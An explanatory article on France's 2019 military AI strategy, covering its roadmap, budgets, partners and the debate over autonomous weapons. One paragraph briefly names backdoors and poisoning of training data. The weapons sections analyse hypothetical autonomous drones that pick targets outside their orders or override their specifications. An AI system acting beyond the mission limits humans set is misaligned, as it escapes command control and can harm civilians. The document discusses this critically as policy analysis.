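# The French Ministry of Armed Forces' 2019 defence AI strategy, "L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense"

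## What is the report, and what future for military AI did it expect?

The Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) is the French defence ministry's first full strategy for military artificial intelligence (AI). It was published in September 2019 as *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*, officially translated as *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*. The ministry's AI Task Force wrote it, so it is also called the Task Force report. It covers how AI might change warfare and how the ministry planned to respond, in areas from weapons to personnel management. It remained the ministry's AI strategy until 8 March 2024, when, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (2025), the minister Sébastien Lecornu unveiled a new one.

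### From the Villani report to the Task Force

In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to work out what France and Europe should do about AI. Villani (2018) advised against spreading public money thinly and picked four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. He chose them largely because they needed the state to act first. He reasoned that banking and insurance were also French strengths, but that private firms there had already started and did not want the state to step in.

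Villani's pages on defence focus on the volume of data. Analysts could get through at best about a fifth of what came in, and Villani expected that share to eventually fall below 2%. New sensors would therefore be of little use without software to sift what they collected. Villani also worried about dependence on foreign suppliers. France's domestic intelligence service was using software from Palantir, an American company, and Villani wanted European firms to be able to do such work in future. Both concerns reappear in the 2019 strategy. Bertrand Rondepierre, who was an engineer at the ministry's procurement agency when he worked on the Villani report, was running the ministry's AI agency by January 2025.

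President Emmanuel Macron adopted the four sectors when he presented the national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. The French Ministry for Higher Education and Research put public funding for AI at €1.5 billion over the presidential term.

A year later, on 5 April 2019, the minister of armed forces, Florence Parly, presented the military side of the plan at Saclay, a research campus outside Paris. Parly (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, began with people who had lost to machines: Garry Kasparov at chess, two professional go players, and Gene Lee, a former US Air Force pilot and instructor whom an AI program beat in a simulated air battle in 2016. Her examples of how France could use AI were more modest. The navy was developing a platform to track shipping worldwide in real time and flag vessels that suddenly left their usual route. She expected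 that robots would soon clear mines and carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. She also openly envied the US Air Force, which had announced a 25% rise in aircraft availability after it began using AI in maintenance.

Parly spent much of the speech on the limits of military AI. It would have to respect international law, remain under sufficient human control and leave responsibility with the commander. She ruled out fully autonomous weapons and promised an ethics committee. She also acknowledged that AI could be unreliable. A bad film recommendation spoils an evening, she said, but a system that looks for underwater mines has to be reliable, and a piece of sticky tape could throw some systems off. French equipment would have to keep working after a breakdown, and pilots would go on learning to fly by sight.

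Parly then announced six areas for investment, funding and recruits to support them, and a new coordination team. She wanted the researchers in the audience to develop AI that was robust and explainable, and that needed little enough data and energy to run on board military equipment. Germany and Britain would be the first foreign partners.

The ministry had thus settled much of its roadmap before the Task Force report existed. According to SDQuebec's *Publication du rapport du ministère des Armées sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2019), Parly asked a dedicated team for an exhaustive report in April and the team delivered it in July. The ministry then decided to release a "public" version, which suggests that a fuller text stayed inside the ministry.

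### A strategy in two parts

The report is a ministerial strategy, not a law, and a later minister could replace it without a vote in parliament. Its funding framework came from the Military Planning Act (LPM), which sets defence spending for several years at a time. The act of that period, law 2018-607 of 13 July 2018, covers 2019 to 2025, as members of the Assemblée nationale noted when they reviewed its first year.

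The Defence Procurement Agency (DGA), which buys and develops the country's future weapons, is largely responsible for carrying out such a strategy. According to IRIS (2020), a Paris think tank, budget cuts and a reform had earlier pushed the DGA towards incremental improvements, as research funding fell by 30% and the directorate in charge of disruptive innovation disappeared. The Defence Innovation Agency (AID) is part of the later effort to revive innovation. It was created on 1 September 2018, reports to the head of the DGA and has a staff of 130, according to ANR (2026), the French research funding agency.

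In the first part of the report, the Ministère des Armées assesses the state of the technology, its benefits and dangers, and the position of rival powers. It ends this part with four guiding principles: France should keep its freedom of action while its forces stay able to operate with allies; use only AI that it can trust and control; make its systems resilient and easy to upgrade; and preserve a core of technology that no foreign supplier controls. The second part is the roadmap, with chapters on ethics and law, data and computing, seven areas of use, organisation, research and international cooperation. Short recommendations appear throughout the text, some with a deadline.

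The Task Force took its definition of AI from the *Journal officiel*, the official gazette, which describes it as a theoretical and practical field concerned with understanding the mechanisms of cognition and reflection and imitating them with hardware and software, in order to assist human activities or take them over. This definition is very broad, and the Task Force conceded that what counts as AI changes over time. Programs that proved geometry theorems had been considered advanced AI thirty years earlier but looked like ordinary algorithms by 2019.

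The Task Force divided AI into two main branches. Symbolic AI reasons from explicit rules, so an engineer can in principle trace how it reached a conclusion. Connectionist AI learns from large collections of examples, mostly using neural networks, without anyone writing down its rules. Neural networks had driven the progress of the previous decade, and they also account for most of the technical risks the Task Force listed.

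Civilian companies led in neural networks, and the ministry accepted that it would mostly adapt their work. It could use the same tools as any large company for accounts or recruitment. But civilian companies did not develop software for sonar, radar or infrared data, and systems on board ships or vehicles often had little power and limited bandwidth. The Task Force therefore concluded that the more military the data or the task, the more the ministry would have to build for itself.

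### What AI would do for French forces

The central promise was speed. According to the Ministère des Armées, AI would sort and cross-check masses of data faster than people can and bring out both broad trends and exceptions. Some of those exceptions are "weak signals", small signs that come before a large change, and an army that catches them is harder to surprise. Staff officers planning an operation would also have time to explore more hypotheses and could test a possible course of action sooner. The result would be faster decisions and, "in the short term", the upper hand over many types of adversary.

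The report also expected AI to make soldiers safer. Robots could enter contaminated areas, fight fires, clear mines or deal with swarms of drones, and analysis of health data would show which postings and conditions make people ill. Drones would accompany piloted aircraft as wingmen. Machines would take over routine work, during which, according to the Task Force, 80% of human errors happen. It called this figure commonly accepted but gave no source.

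The Task Force also made a bolder forecast, that AI would improve compliance with three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. The Task Force argued that a commander with a better picture of the battlefield can identify people more reliably, match a weapon's effects to the threat and avoid unnecessary force.

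The argument is sound, but no trial or figures support it, and it depends on the picture being accurate. A few pages later, the Task Force explained how a neural network can misread an image. The argument is also in some tension with the promise of speed, because civilians benefit if commanders use the time they gain to check a target, but may not if commanders use it to strike sooner. The Task Force did add the condition that the technology be well regulated and under control.

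### Paths to instability

The Ministère des Armées judged that AI was not yet mature enough to upset the balance of forces or change the nature of warfare. But costs were falling, and new ways of fighting could appear in the short term. Hostile AI might learn to predict French tactics. An enemy might paralyse French command by deceiving or hijacking its systems, and cyberattacks would come faster and in greater numbers.

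Beyond these direct threats, the Task Force worried about relations between states. It observed that most governments believed AI could move them up the military hierarchy, and that mastering a few key technologies might be enough. That belief feeds an arms race, in which rapid small advances in detection, attack or decision-making add up to a sudden break that leaves some states behind.

From there the Task Force saw several ways in which a crisis could escalate:

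- A state fears a technological surprise. It cannot see what its rival's software can do, so it may assume the worst.
- A state is tempted to strike first, either pre-emptively, against an attack that it thinks imminent, or preventively, against a rival that it expects to become stronger.
- Technology advances faster than diplomacy, and governments have no time to agree on arms control measures that might have calmed either fear.

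These dangers make each other worse. Two governments that could inspect each other's systems, or at least agree on what not to build, would have less reason to fear surprise and less to gain from striking first. But the Task Force did not really address its own part in this. It warned in its introduction that any country that dropped out of the AI race would never catch up, and gave this as the main reason for France to stay in. That warning is close to the fear it listed as a cause of escalation.

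Among weaker actors, armed groups could buy civilian technology off the shelf and use it for tactical surprise, while some states could invest in cyberattacks or disinformation. The Task Force mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) and software that manipulates voices or analyses the behaviour of groups of voters. It worried that if people could no longer tell real from fake, democratic governments would lose credibility even when they told the truth.

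### Technical risks and the ranking of powers

France's own AI could fail too. Someone can make a neural network misread an image by altering it too slightly for a human to notice. The Ministère des Armées was also concerned about training data. If the examples do not represent the situations in which soldiers will use a system, its results will be unintentionally biased. An enemy with access to the data or the model can bias the results deliberately, and may even plant an error that appears only when triggered. An outsider who knows how engineers trained a system may also be able to reconstruct sensitive data from it, which could include military secrets.

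Even without enemy action, some systems produce results that nobody can explain, so commanders will hesitate to trust them with critical tasks. People may also trust AI too much and forget how to work without it. The Task Force therefore wanted units to train regularly with minimal help from AI.

The Task Force ranked the United States and China as AI "superpowers", out of reach of every other country, including France, because they had the data, the money and the giant companies. China had more power to direct its companies than the United States did. It could order private firms to work with its army, whereas in the United States Google employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse military imagery. The European Union came next, as an emerging middle power. Its strictness on law and ethics might let it set standards for others, or might hold back its own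 research and companies.

The report placed France in a "second circle" with Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Canada, countries with real assets but without critical mass. French research was strong and often rated the best in Europe, but the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel were better at turning research into products. The report therefore advised France to look for niches and partners.

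### The forecasts against events

The report's expectation of early disruption has held up well. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than three years after the report came out. In *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Clapp (2025) concluded that the war had demonstrated AI's critical role in intelligence gathering, autonomous systems and cyber operations, all of which the Task Force had singled out. It is harder to say whether the "nature of warfare" has changed, because the Task Force never defined the phrase.

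Cheap civilian technology has also had the levelling effect that the Task Force predicted, according to a report by Gicat, a French defence industry trade association, summarised in Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire*. Gicat says that low-cost drones assembled from civilian parts have evened out the balance of forces and made the technological superiority of Western armies partly obsolete. New weapons and countermeasures now follow each other within months, it adds. These claims call for some caution, because Gicat represents companies that sell such equipment and wants faster deployment. Its main example is a war between two states, whereas the Task Force had thought first of non-state groups. The drones are also better evidence for the power of cheap hardware than for that of AI, whose contribution is hard to separate.

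In April 2025 Clapp still described China and the United States, the countries at the top of the Task Force's ranking, as the two contenders for leadership in a global AI arms race. But Clapp also reported heavy Russian investment in military AI, and Russia does not appear in the ranking. This was a serious omission for a French defence ministry, because a country without leading AI companies can still learn quickly how to use AI in a war.

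The forecast about timing has aged worst. In 2019 Parly told her audience that everything was at stake at that moment, and the Task Force called any lag irreversible. In January 2025, the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale opened its hearing of Rondepierre with a warning from the minister of the day that the French army would either take its place in AI or fall behind. If that choice was still open in 2025, the 2019 deadline was wrong. Even if the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 started a new race, a lag is not irreversible when a country that misses one race can hope to enter the next.

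The escalation scenarios cannot yet be judged. An arms race is under way, as the Task Force expected, but that is only the first step towards a war that begins because one side fears the other's algorithms. Such a war would be hard to recognise even afterwards, since governments that strike first usually give other reasons. The forecast about deepfakes is also hard to judge, because voters lose trust in their governments for many reasons and it is difficult to isolate the effect of fake recordings.

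## What did the roadmap commit the ministry to do?

The roadmap starts from the report's four guiding principles. The Ministère des Armées argued that, to keep its freedom of action, France had to counter hostile AI as well as use its own. It also had to keep up with the leading military powers in a coalition. NATO and EU allies were already building AI into their systems, and forces that fight together need common technical standards.

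Trustworthy AI meant robust, secure systems that had no "black box" effect and for whose actions a human remained responsible. The Task Force expected a soldier working with such a system to outperform either one alone, but offered no evidence for this.

AI can make forces more resilient. If an enemy jams communications, a vehicle with some autonomous functions can carry on where a remote-controlled one would stop. But AI can also fail, so units were to train to manage with as little of it as possible. Resilience also required planning for upgrades. Much military equipment stays in service for more than fifty years and AI changes far faster than that, so equipment being designed in 2019 needed to include AI early and leave room to update it for decades.

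The last principle, a "sovereign core" of technology under French control, was the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the plan. The ministry wanted to benefit from products made by the big digital companies, most of them American or Chinese. Training large neural networks also takes a lot of computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market for renting it. France would fall behind without any of these products and services, but accepting them all would make its defence dependent on foreign companies.

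The Task Force's solution was to divide AI into layers. The basic algorithms are mostly open source, so France would use them too, except where an enemy might learn too much by reverse engineering. Companies guard their settings, their training data and the way they combine algorithms, and the ministry wanted its own control over these. For weapons, it also wanted to audit the algorithms and the data behind them, and to be able to modify them. The division is sensible but doesn't cover computing power, which the Task Force addressed in its cloud plans.

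The commitments that follow from these principles vary widely in how specific they are. The Task Force listed about a dozen recommendations separately from the main text. Only one, to set up an ethics committee by the end of 2019, has a deadline. Only one other includes a number, about ten members for a new coordination unit. Under the rest, the ministry was to "integrate", "steer" or "participate actively", which it could claim to have done after almost any effort. The body of the report has more dates and figures, but some of those are also hard to check.

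### How much trust does a system need?

The Ministère des Armées did not want a single safety threshold for all AI. It wanted a "just level" of trust for each application, and described how engineers should find it:

1. They analyse the risks of every system, starting in the design phase.
2. They rank the system's functions by criticality, in other words by how much harm a failure would do.
3. From this ranking they derive requirements for developing the system, for qualifying it (testing it before it enters service) and for monitoring it in use.
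4. If a function is critical enough, they may have to rule out some techniques, or require a human to validate the result before the software goes on to the next step.

A chart in the report rates the risk of using three techniques: rule-based systems, neural networks, and neural networks with a second algorithm that keeps their behaviour within bounds. It rates each one for functions ranging from film recommendations to software on which flight safety depends. Some combinations carry an acceptable risk. Others are admissible only with special measures, either technical ones or limits on how people use the system. The rest carry a risk that is inadmissible given current knowledge, and the ministry would not authorise the technique for that function, though it could authorise it for another function in the same aircraft.

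The third step is the difficult one because existing standards for critical software do not suit neural networks. In aviation, cars, nuclear power and railways, the standards require software to perform well in tests and also govern how engineers develop it. The Task Force did not spell out why this approach fails for neural networks, but one reason is that an inspector of ordinary software can start from a requirement and find the code that fulfils it, whereas a neural network that recognises tanks has no such code. Tiny changes to an image can also fool the network, so good test results do not guarantee that it will identify the next image correctly.

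The Task Force wanted specialists in critical software and in AI to develop new standards together, covering robustness, the preparation of training data, and testing. France's standards body, AFNOR, had set up a commission in 2018, but international work had not gone much beyond a common vocabulary and system architectures. The ministry also had a commercial interest in the standards, because most countries refer to them in their contracts and a badly chosen one could shut French companies out of export markets. Systems bought abroad would face requirements comparable to those for French ones. Certification was an important goal, but the Task Force set no date for it.

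In the meantime, Parly had asked the DGA to write a guide to the controlled development of AI systems. Krajecki and Serfaty (2021) describe what seems to be the result in *L'Intelligence Artificielle dans les systèmes de défense*, a presentation from the coordination unit. The document covers specification, qualification, data, computer security and user acceptance, and they say it is meant to raise awareness and help people think. That is useful for engineers but much weaker than a standard the ministry could enforce against a supplier.

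### Data and the cloud

The ministry proposed to treat data as a strategic asset. In her speech, Parly worried that it was losing or wasting data because it lacked the tools to collect, store and process it. She also warned defence companies against holding on to data as their property. The ministry's departments kept their data separately, so it would first map what existed and identify what was sensitive. It would then set rules for sharing, which the Task Force compared to a highway code, and decide who was responsible for what. New equipment would have to record data from its sensors, both to train future systems and to help investigators after a malfunction. This requires a lot of storage, since a single Rafale fighter produces 40 terabytes an hour.

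The plan had three phases:

- **2018-2019:** build a first set of tools and methods, mainly with POCEAD, an interim platform for opening up and using the ministry's data.
- **2020:** consolidate them with the lessons from POCEAD and from the first uses of ARTEMIS.
- **2021:** reach "organisational maturity" in handling data, as ARTEMIS goes into production.

ARTEMIS was the permanent solution. Krajecki and Serfaty describe it as a single, secure and sovereign infrastructure for analysing very large amounts of data, which the whole ministry would share and outside developers could build on. Its entry into production is the only event in the three phases that an outsider could easily observe, because the Task Force did not define organisational maturity. Both the software for planning operations and the detection of cyberattacks would run on ARTEMIS, so a delay to it would hold up other parts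 of the strategy.

The Task Force planned a three-tier cloud for computing power. The ministry's network directorate would run a private cloud to support operations directly. A trusted company would host a second cloud, with resources reserved for the ministry and a space for sharing work with its partners. The third tier was the public cloud, which would give the ministry access to new civilian technology. Software was supposed to move easily between tiers. This arrangement addresses the sovereignty problem reasonably well, because the ministry can use foreign services for ordinary work and keep sensitive work on machines it controls. But the Task Force gave no date, budget or capacity for any of the tiers.

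### Seven areas of use

Parly had named six priority areas for investment and said that the list did not exclude health, personnel and administration. The Ministère des Armées made those three fields a seventh priority area.

| Area | An example from the report |
|---|---|
| Decision support and planning | Software recalculates a battlegroup's routes and tasks during an operation |
| Collaborative combat | Radios find and use frequencies that a coalition partner has temporarily left free |
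| Cyber defence and influence | Software spots an intrusion in the weeks or months before it does damage |
| Logistics and maintenance | Each vehicle gets its own maintenance schedule, according to how its parts have worn |
| Intelligence | Software filters and translates material and cross-checks it against military sources |
| Robotics and autonomy | A robot "mule" follows a human leader |
| Administration and health | Software processes invoices, or warns that a crew is tired |

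Maintenance was the application closest to practical use, because civilian companies had already started using AI for it. The next version of the Rafale, which the ministry ordered in early 2019, would include software to improve the aircraft's availability. Parly had also asked the navy to try predictive maintenance on the engines of some frigates, and the air force was running a similar project with Britain and the United States on its C-130J transport aircraft.

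The strategy's example of decision support is a combined-arms battlegroup, a force that mixes infantry, armoured vehicles and other units. Before the operation, software assigns each vehicle or group of vehicles a mission and a recommended route, based on the type of vehicle, where it can drive, what it can do and which threats the army has recorded in the area. During the operation, all the vehicles share a map that updates in real time. If a vehicle's sensors detect something the planners did not know about, such as a blocked bridge, the vehicle can trigger replanning, and the software works out new routes and may reassign tasks.

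The technique behind this is operations research, which the Task Force counted as a branch of AI. The software searches for a plan that best meets one or more objectives, such as arriving early, without breaking any constraints, such as the fuel available. The computing power needed to find the best plan often grows exponentially with the number of objectives and constraints, so the software uses heuristics, shortcuts that narrow the search and find a nearly optimal plan in a reasonable time. Some methods produce several compromises instead of one answer. This suits a military commander, who can choose between, for example, a faster plan and one less exposed to enemy fire, depending on what matters more that day.

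The Task Force wrote that decision support would give fighters informed choices while leaving the decision to humans. In its example, however, the vehicles themselves can trigger a new plan, and nobody approves the new routes before the drivers follow them. Perhaps the Task Force took approval for granted, but a commander who receives a new plan every few minutes may approve it without studying it. The roadmap contains no rule about how much time or information a person needs to make a real decision.

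### People and money

To coordinate this work, the ministry created the Defence AI Coordination Unit (CCIAD), a permanent team of about ten experts inside the Defence Innovation Agency. *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, a parliamentary opinion on the 2020 defence budget, reported in October 2019 that the unit existed (Baichère, 2019). The unit's director was also the ministry's AI coordinator and reported to a committee chaired by the head of the DGA.

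The roadmap placed two circles of people around the CCIAD. The inner circle consisted of AI coordinators from the armed forces and the ministry's other branches, along with the people responsible for shared issues such as ethics and law. They would suggest uses for AI and spread good practice. The outer circle was made up of people running projects, including an AI architect or expert whom the DGA would place in the team of every weapons programme with an AI component. These placements were probably the most effective part of the design, because a specialist inside a programme can influence what it buys, while the ten-person CCIAD had to rely mostly on persuasion. A separate commission kept authority over data policy, although nearly everything the CCIAD wanted to do required data.

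The Task Force estimated that the ministry would need about 80 AI specialists in 2020 and about 200 in 2023, 130 of them at the DGA. It said these figures were preliminary and needed further work, but Parly had already promised the 200, four times the 50 recruits she had announced a year earlier. She had also said that about a hundred would work at the DGA's technical centre in Bruz, in Brittany. Private companies, especially around Paris, offered young engineers high salaries and early responsibility, and the ministry hoped to compete by offering unusual data, partnerships with research organisations and direct contact with operations.

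The ministry planned to spend more than €700 million on equipment and upstream studies for AI from 2019 to 2025, the period of the Military Planning Act. Upstream studies are research that prepares technology for future weapons. Elsewhere in the report, the Task Force put spending on upstream studies for AI at nearly €430 million over the same period. It did not explain how the two figures relate, but the €430 million is almost certainly part of the €700 million, since the larger figure includes upstream studies. That leaves roughly €270 million for equipment.

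The larger figure matches the €100 million a year for seven years that Parly had promised in April 2019. The smaller one, from the Task Force, is very close to what one earlier report implied for studies alone. Defense News' *France to increase investment in AI for future weapon systems* (2018) reported that Parly planned to raise AI spending over time to €100 million a year, with about half for studies and some €10 million for testing and integrating existing AI. The Journal de l'Aviation, which described the €100 million as the budget of the new innovation agency, put the studies at about €60 million a year, up from €10 million. That comes to about €420 million over seven years.

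The €700 million was largely an earlier promise added up over seven years, and the Task Force wrote that the ministry had already planned it. However, in 2018 the plan was for spending to rise gradually to €100 million a year, whereas by 2019 that was the average for the whole period. The ministry had either increased its planned spending or started counting more things as AI.

It is hard to tell which, because the ministry did not clearly define what counted as AI spending. In her speech, Parly said the €100 million was for the "core" of AI, and that the total would be much higher if it included every system that used AI. But when Loïc Kervran asked her about funding in the Assemblée nationale that same month (*Intelligence artificielle dans les armées*), she said the money was for all technologies linked to AI. Without a list of what counted, nobody outside the ministry could verify that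 it had spent the full amount.

The increase in research was still substantial. The €430 million is about €61 million a year, or 8% of the €758.5 million that Baichère gives for all upstream studies in the 2019 budget. The ministry wanted to direct this research towards critical systems, where civilian AI was weakest. Some of the work would be done through competitions such as MALIN, in which six teams spent three years trying to locate people indoors without GPS. France's national metrology and testing laboratory would help the ministry measure the results of the research it funded. The Task Force also promised a mechanism to get successful research into procurement, but did not say how it would work.

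### Foreign partners

The Ministère des Armées sorted possible partners into three circles. The first and closest would be the major European countries with which France already had large joint programmes, above all Germany and the United Kingdom. NATO was also a preferred setting for cooperation. The second circle was the United States, Australia and India. Australia was buying French submarines and India was buying Rafale jets, and the Task Force expected the submarines and jets to include a good deal of AI. The third circle was Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, with which France would work on occasional projects that might lead to closer cooperation. The Task Force expected the circles to change over time, and attached no dates, sums or specific projects to them.

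The Task Force was more precise about the work that France could share. It looked for subjects on which France could cooperate without giving up its own skills or handing over classified data. These included strategic planning, human-machine interfaces, training, tools for searching intelligence data, and maintenance for countries that used the same equipment. Medicine and administration were easier still to share. In robotics, France could share software for advanced behaviour, but not for robots and drones that had combat roles or carried highly sensitive sensors. Of the seven areas, the list omits only cyber defence and influence, and the Task Force did not explain why.

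## What did the strategy say about autonomous weapons, and has that position held?

The strategy's position on autonomous weapons depends on how the term is defined. In French official usage, a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS, or SALA in French) is one that can act outside all human control and change its own mission. In her Saclay speech, Parly said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine that escaped all human control. She said that such machines had no operational value for a state whose forces respect international law, and that France would not deploy them. The Task Force took the same position in its report.

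Parly ruled out only weapons that escape all human control. She did not promise that a person would approve every shot, so France remained free to build a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets, as long as an officer can still recall it.

For weapons with less autonomy, the strategy relied on Parly's three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control and permanent command responsibility. She said people would define and validate a weapon's operating rules, rules of use and rules of engagement. They would also exercise "sufficient" control over it once deployed, but she did not say how much that was.

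Parly's promise of stronger legal review was more concrete. Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Parly wanted programme directors, military staffs and lawyers to carry out this review together as part of a reform of weapons programmes. Because software changes, the review helps only if it continues after delivery. French procedure requires a new review when an upgrade could cast doubt on the earlier legal opinion.

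### The argument against a preventive ban

The Task Force opposed a preventive ban on LAWS. It argued that they did not exist and that a ban would hinder an answer to the problems they raised. Combined with Parly's speech, the argument runs as follows:

1. A LAWS is a weapon that acts outside all human control and can change its mission or give itself a new one.
2. No such weapon exists. Parly was categorical that none was present in any theatre of operations.
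3. Irresponsible states may develop one some day, and armed groups may get hold of it.
4. An answer therefore has to win the agreement of other states. Parly considered the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, the only forum that was universal, credible and effective.
5. A ban on a weapon that nobody has built would hinder such an answer.

France should therefore keep the talks going and invest in research, without supporting a ban. This conclusion depends mainly on the final premise, since the other four are just as compatible with banning the weapon early. Two possible reasons for that premise appear in the *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) by the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the ministry. The committee worried that rejecting LAWS might lead to rejecting useful automation in other weapons. It also wanted French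 researchers to keep studying autonomy so that France could defend itself against an enemy's LAWS.

The main objection is that the French definition excludes almost every real weapon. The committee itself noted that the definition describes an "extreme level" of autonomy. It added that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed it to do so. If they are right, the weapon France has renounced is impossible to build.

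Other definitions are much broader. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts any weapon with autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. The committee said the Phalanx, a gun system that defends American warships, can detect, select and destroy targets without human intervention within a set framework. The Phalanx therefore fits the ICRC definition, under which autonomous weapons were in service long before 2019.

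In a July 2020 report, which the committee quoted, the French members of parliament Gouttefarde and Ganay sought a middle way between the government's definition of LAWS and those of most campaigners. They defined LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Unlike the government, they did not require the weapon to rewrite its mission, but they still concluded that LAWS did not yet exist. They also criticised the broad definitions that most campaigners preferred, some of which would include even the remotely piloted drones that French troops used in the Sahel.

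France's narrow definition of LAWS creates a dilemma for its argument against a ban. A ban on only those weapons would not require France to give up anything, since it has already renounced them. France could not oppose a broader ban on the grounds that the weapons do not exist. It could reply that negotiations over the narrow class might end in a broad ban, but that is a reason to word the ban carefully, not to oppose one altogether.

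Blinding lasers are the usual counterexample to the idea that a ban should wait until the weapon exists. In 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely in combat. Supporters of the French position can answer that such a laser has one recognisable purpose, whereas autonomy depends on software, which may differ between two otherwise identical drones. A ban on LAWS would be harder to write and verify, but it would be just as hard after someone had built the weapon, so the precedent still counts against waiting. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also called on states to work urgently on limits to autonomy and insisted on human control over the use of force.

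### The ethics committee

Parly launched the promised ethics committee on 10 January 2020, ten days after the Task Force's deadline. According to the French defence ministry's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), the committee has 18 members, whom the minister nominates for three years and can reappoint once. It advises political and military leaders but cannot block a weapon.

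Parly had wanted people from the ministry to debate with outsiders from science, philosophy, law and history, and the first committee largely fitted this aim. Bernard Pêcheur of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chaired it, with a former chief of the defence staff as his deputy. The members included a neurologist, a professor of geopolitics and a philosopher who was also a jurist. But at least half were serving or retired officers or officials of the ministry, and none came from a humanitarian or disarmament organisation. The members since March 2023 include several academics, but none with a listed post in philosophy.

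The committee is therefore closer to an internal adviser than to an independent check, though it does publish its opinions. By the end of 2024 it had issued six, on subjects from "augmented" soldiers to space defence. Parly asked it for an opinion on autonomous weapons on the day she launched it.

### The line between LAWS and SALIA

The committee delivered that opinion on 29 April 2021, with six principles and 25 guidelines. It supported the refusal to use LAWS and extended it to making and exporting them, for four reasons:

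- LAWS would break the chain of command.
- They would violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces.
- Nobody could be sure that they would comply with IHL.
- They would be contrary to military ethics, which demand honour, dignity, humanity and controlled use of force.

The two reasons about command follow almost directly from the definition, since a weapon outside all human control is also outside the chain of command. The argument from IHL has more substance, but it applies to other weapons too. The committee's example was a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma in the same way, and it would be hard to program a machine to resolve it. The same dilemma could arise with a weapon that engages people within limits set by a commander.

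The committee accepted lethal weapons systems integrating autonomy, which it called SALIA in the French original, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), under certain conditions. The official English translation calls them "partially autonomous", which makes them sound more limited. After assessing the situation, a commander can assign a SALIA certain critical tasks, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target, within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

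The committee saw several military advantages in SALIA. They could respond to missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or to a swarm of small armed drones. They could stay on watch longer than soldiers, keep them out of contaminated areas and perhaps strike more precisely. In return, it asked for strict rules of use:

- For each mission, the command sets the target, the limits of time and space, and the rules of engagement. The weapon cannot depart from them on its own.
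- Only the chain of command can change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
- Even in an emergency, the chain of command has to approve a new framework explicitly.
- One SALIA cannot give another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval.
- The command evaluates the consequences of lethal actions, and people keep the means to control the weapon, with an emergency shutdown if necessary.

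The committee also preferred machine learning to take place outside missions, because a weapon that learns in combat may behave in ways nobody tested.

These rules are much more precise than "sufficient human control". But the committee admitted that in exceptional cases a commander might accept a weapon overriding its specifications if this brought an operational advantage. It concluded that proper use alone could not distinguish SALIA from LAWS, so technical and organisational safeguards were also needed. The distinction therefore depends heavily on engineering and certification, which the ministry had not yet worked out for neural networks.

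A member of the committee defended the distinction in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, arguing that partial autonomy could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions. Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *Frankreich* (2021), a short response from a German anti-militarist group, was much more critical. The group thought that France wanted machines to do almost everything as long as a human made the final decision, and that no human could make that decision properly given the speed and the amount of material.

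That objection slightly misreads the committee's position, which is more permissive. A SALIA may carry out the engagement itself, so the last human decision may come when the commander sets the limits of the mission. But the group has good reason to worry about speed. The committee itself listed blind trust in machines and the gradual removal of humans as reactions get faster among the risks. It wanted soldiers to have enough information to follow a mission and take over, but set no minimum time for them to do so.

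### A drone swarm under three definitions

In one of the Task Force's examples, a swarm of drones crosses hostile ground to reach a target. The swarm's classification depends on what the drones are allowed to decide on the way, as a comparison of three versions shows.

France defended its official definition of autonomous weapons in the CCW in August 2019. The definition covers only weapons that can define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation and that use lethal force without any form of human control or oversight.

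| What the swarm can do | LAWS under the French definition of 2019? | SALIA under the committee's test? | Autonomous weapon for the Red Cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses its route to a fixed target that the commander selected | No | No, if it automates only navigation | No |
| It searches an area for enemy launchers and attacks those it finds, within limits that the commander set | No | Yes, if it has the required safeguards | Yes |
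| It can leave the area or attack a new kind of target without approval | Only if no human control or oversight remains | No, it breaks the conditions | Yes |

The main disagreement is about the middle version. The Red Cross considers it an autonomous weapon because the drones select and attack their targets, while France considers it a weapon that a commander may legitimately use. If a drone is shot down, the others can divide its tasks among themselves, as long as they stay within the original mission.

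In the last version, the drones detect an air-defence radar that was not in their orders and select it as a target. The committee's rules forbid this, because only the chain of command can change the targets. But if an operator can still call the swarm back, some human control remains, so the swarm does not meet the official definition of a LAWS. The government has not clearly renounced such a weapon, even though the committee rejects it.

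Jamming makes the rules harder to follow, because an autonomous swarm that loses the link to its operators can carry on but cannot receive a new framework. It has to continue within the old one, turn back or destroy itself. The committee mentioned the last two as possible safeguards. In battle, commanders would be under pressure to write the original framework so broadly that the drones never needed a new one.

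### Did the 2025 opinion loosen the rules?

The opinion the French defence ministry published in January 2025 covers military AI in general and sets out nine principles and twelve guidelines. The committee again wrote that an AI system cannot bear responsibility. It asked for clear responsibilities for everyone from data labellers to commanders, and defended an officer's right to disagree with a machine.

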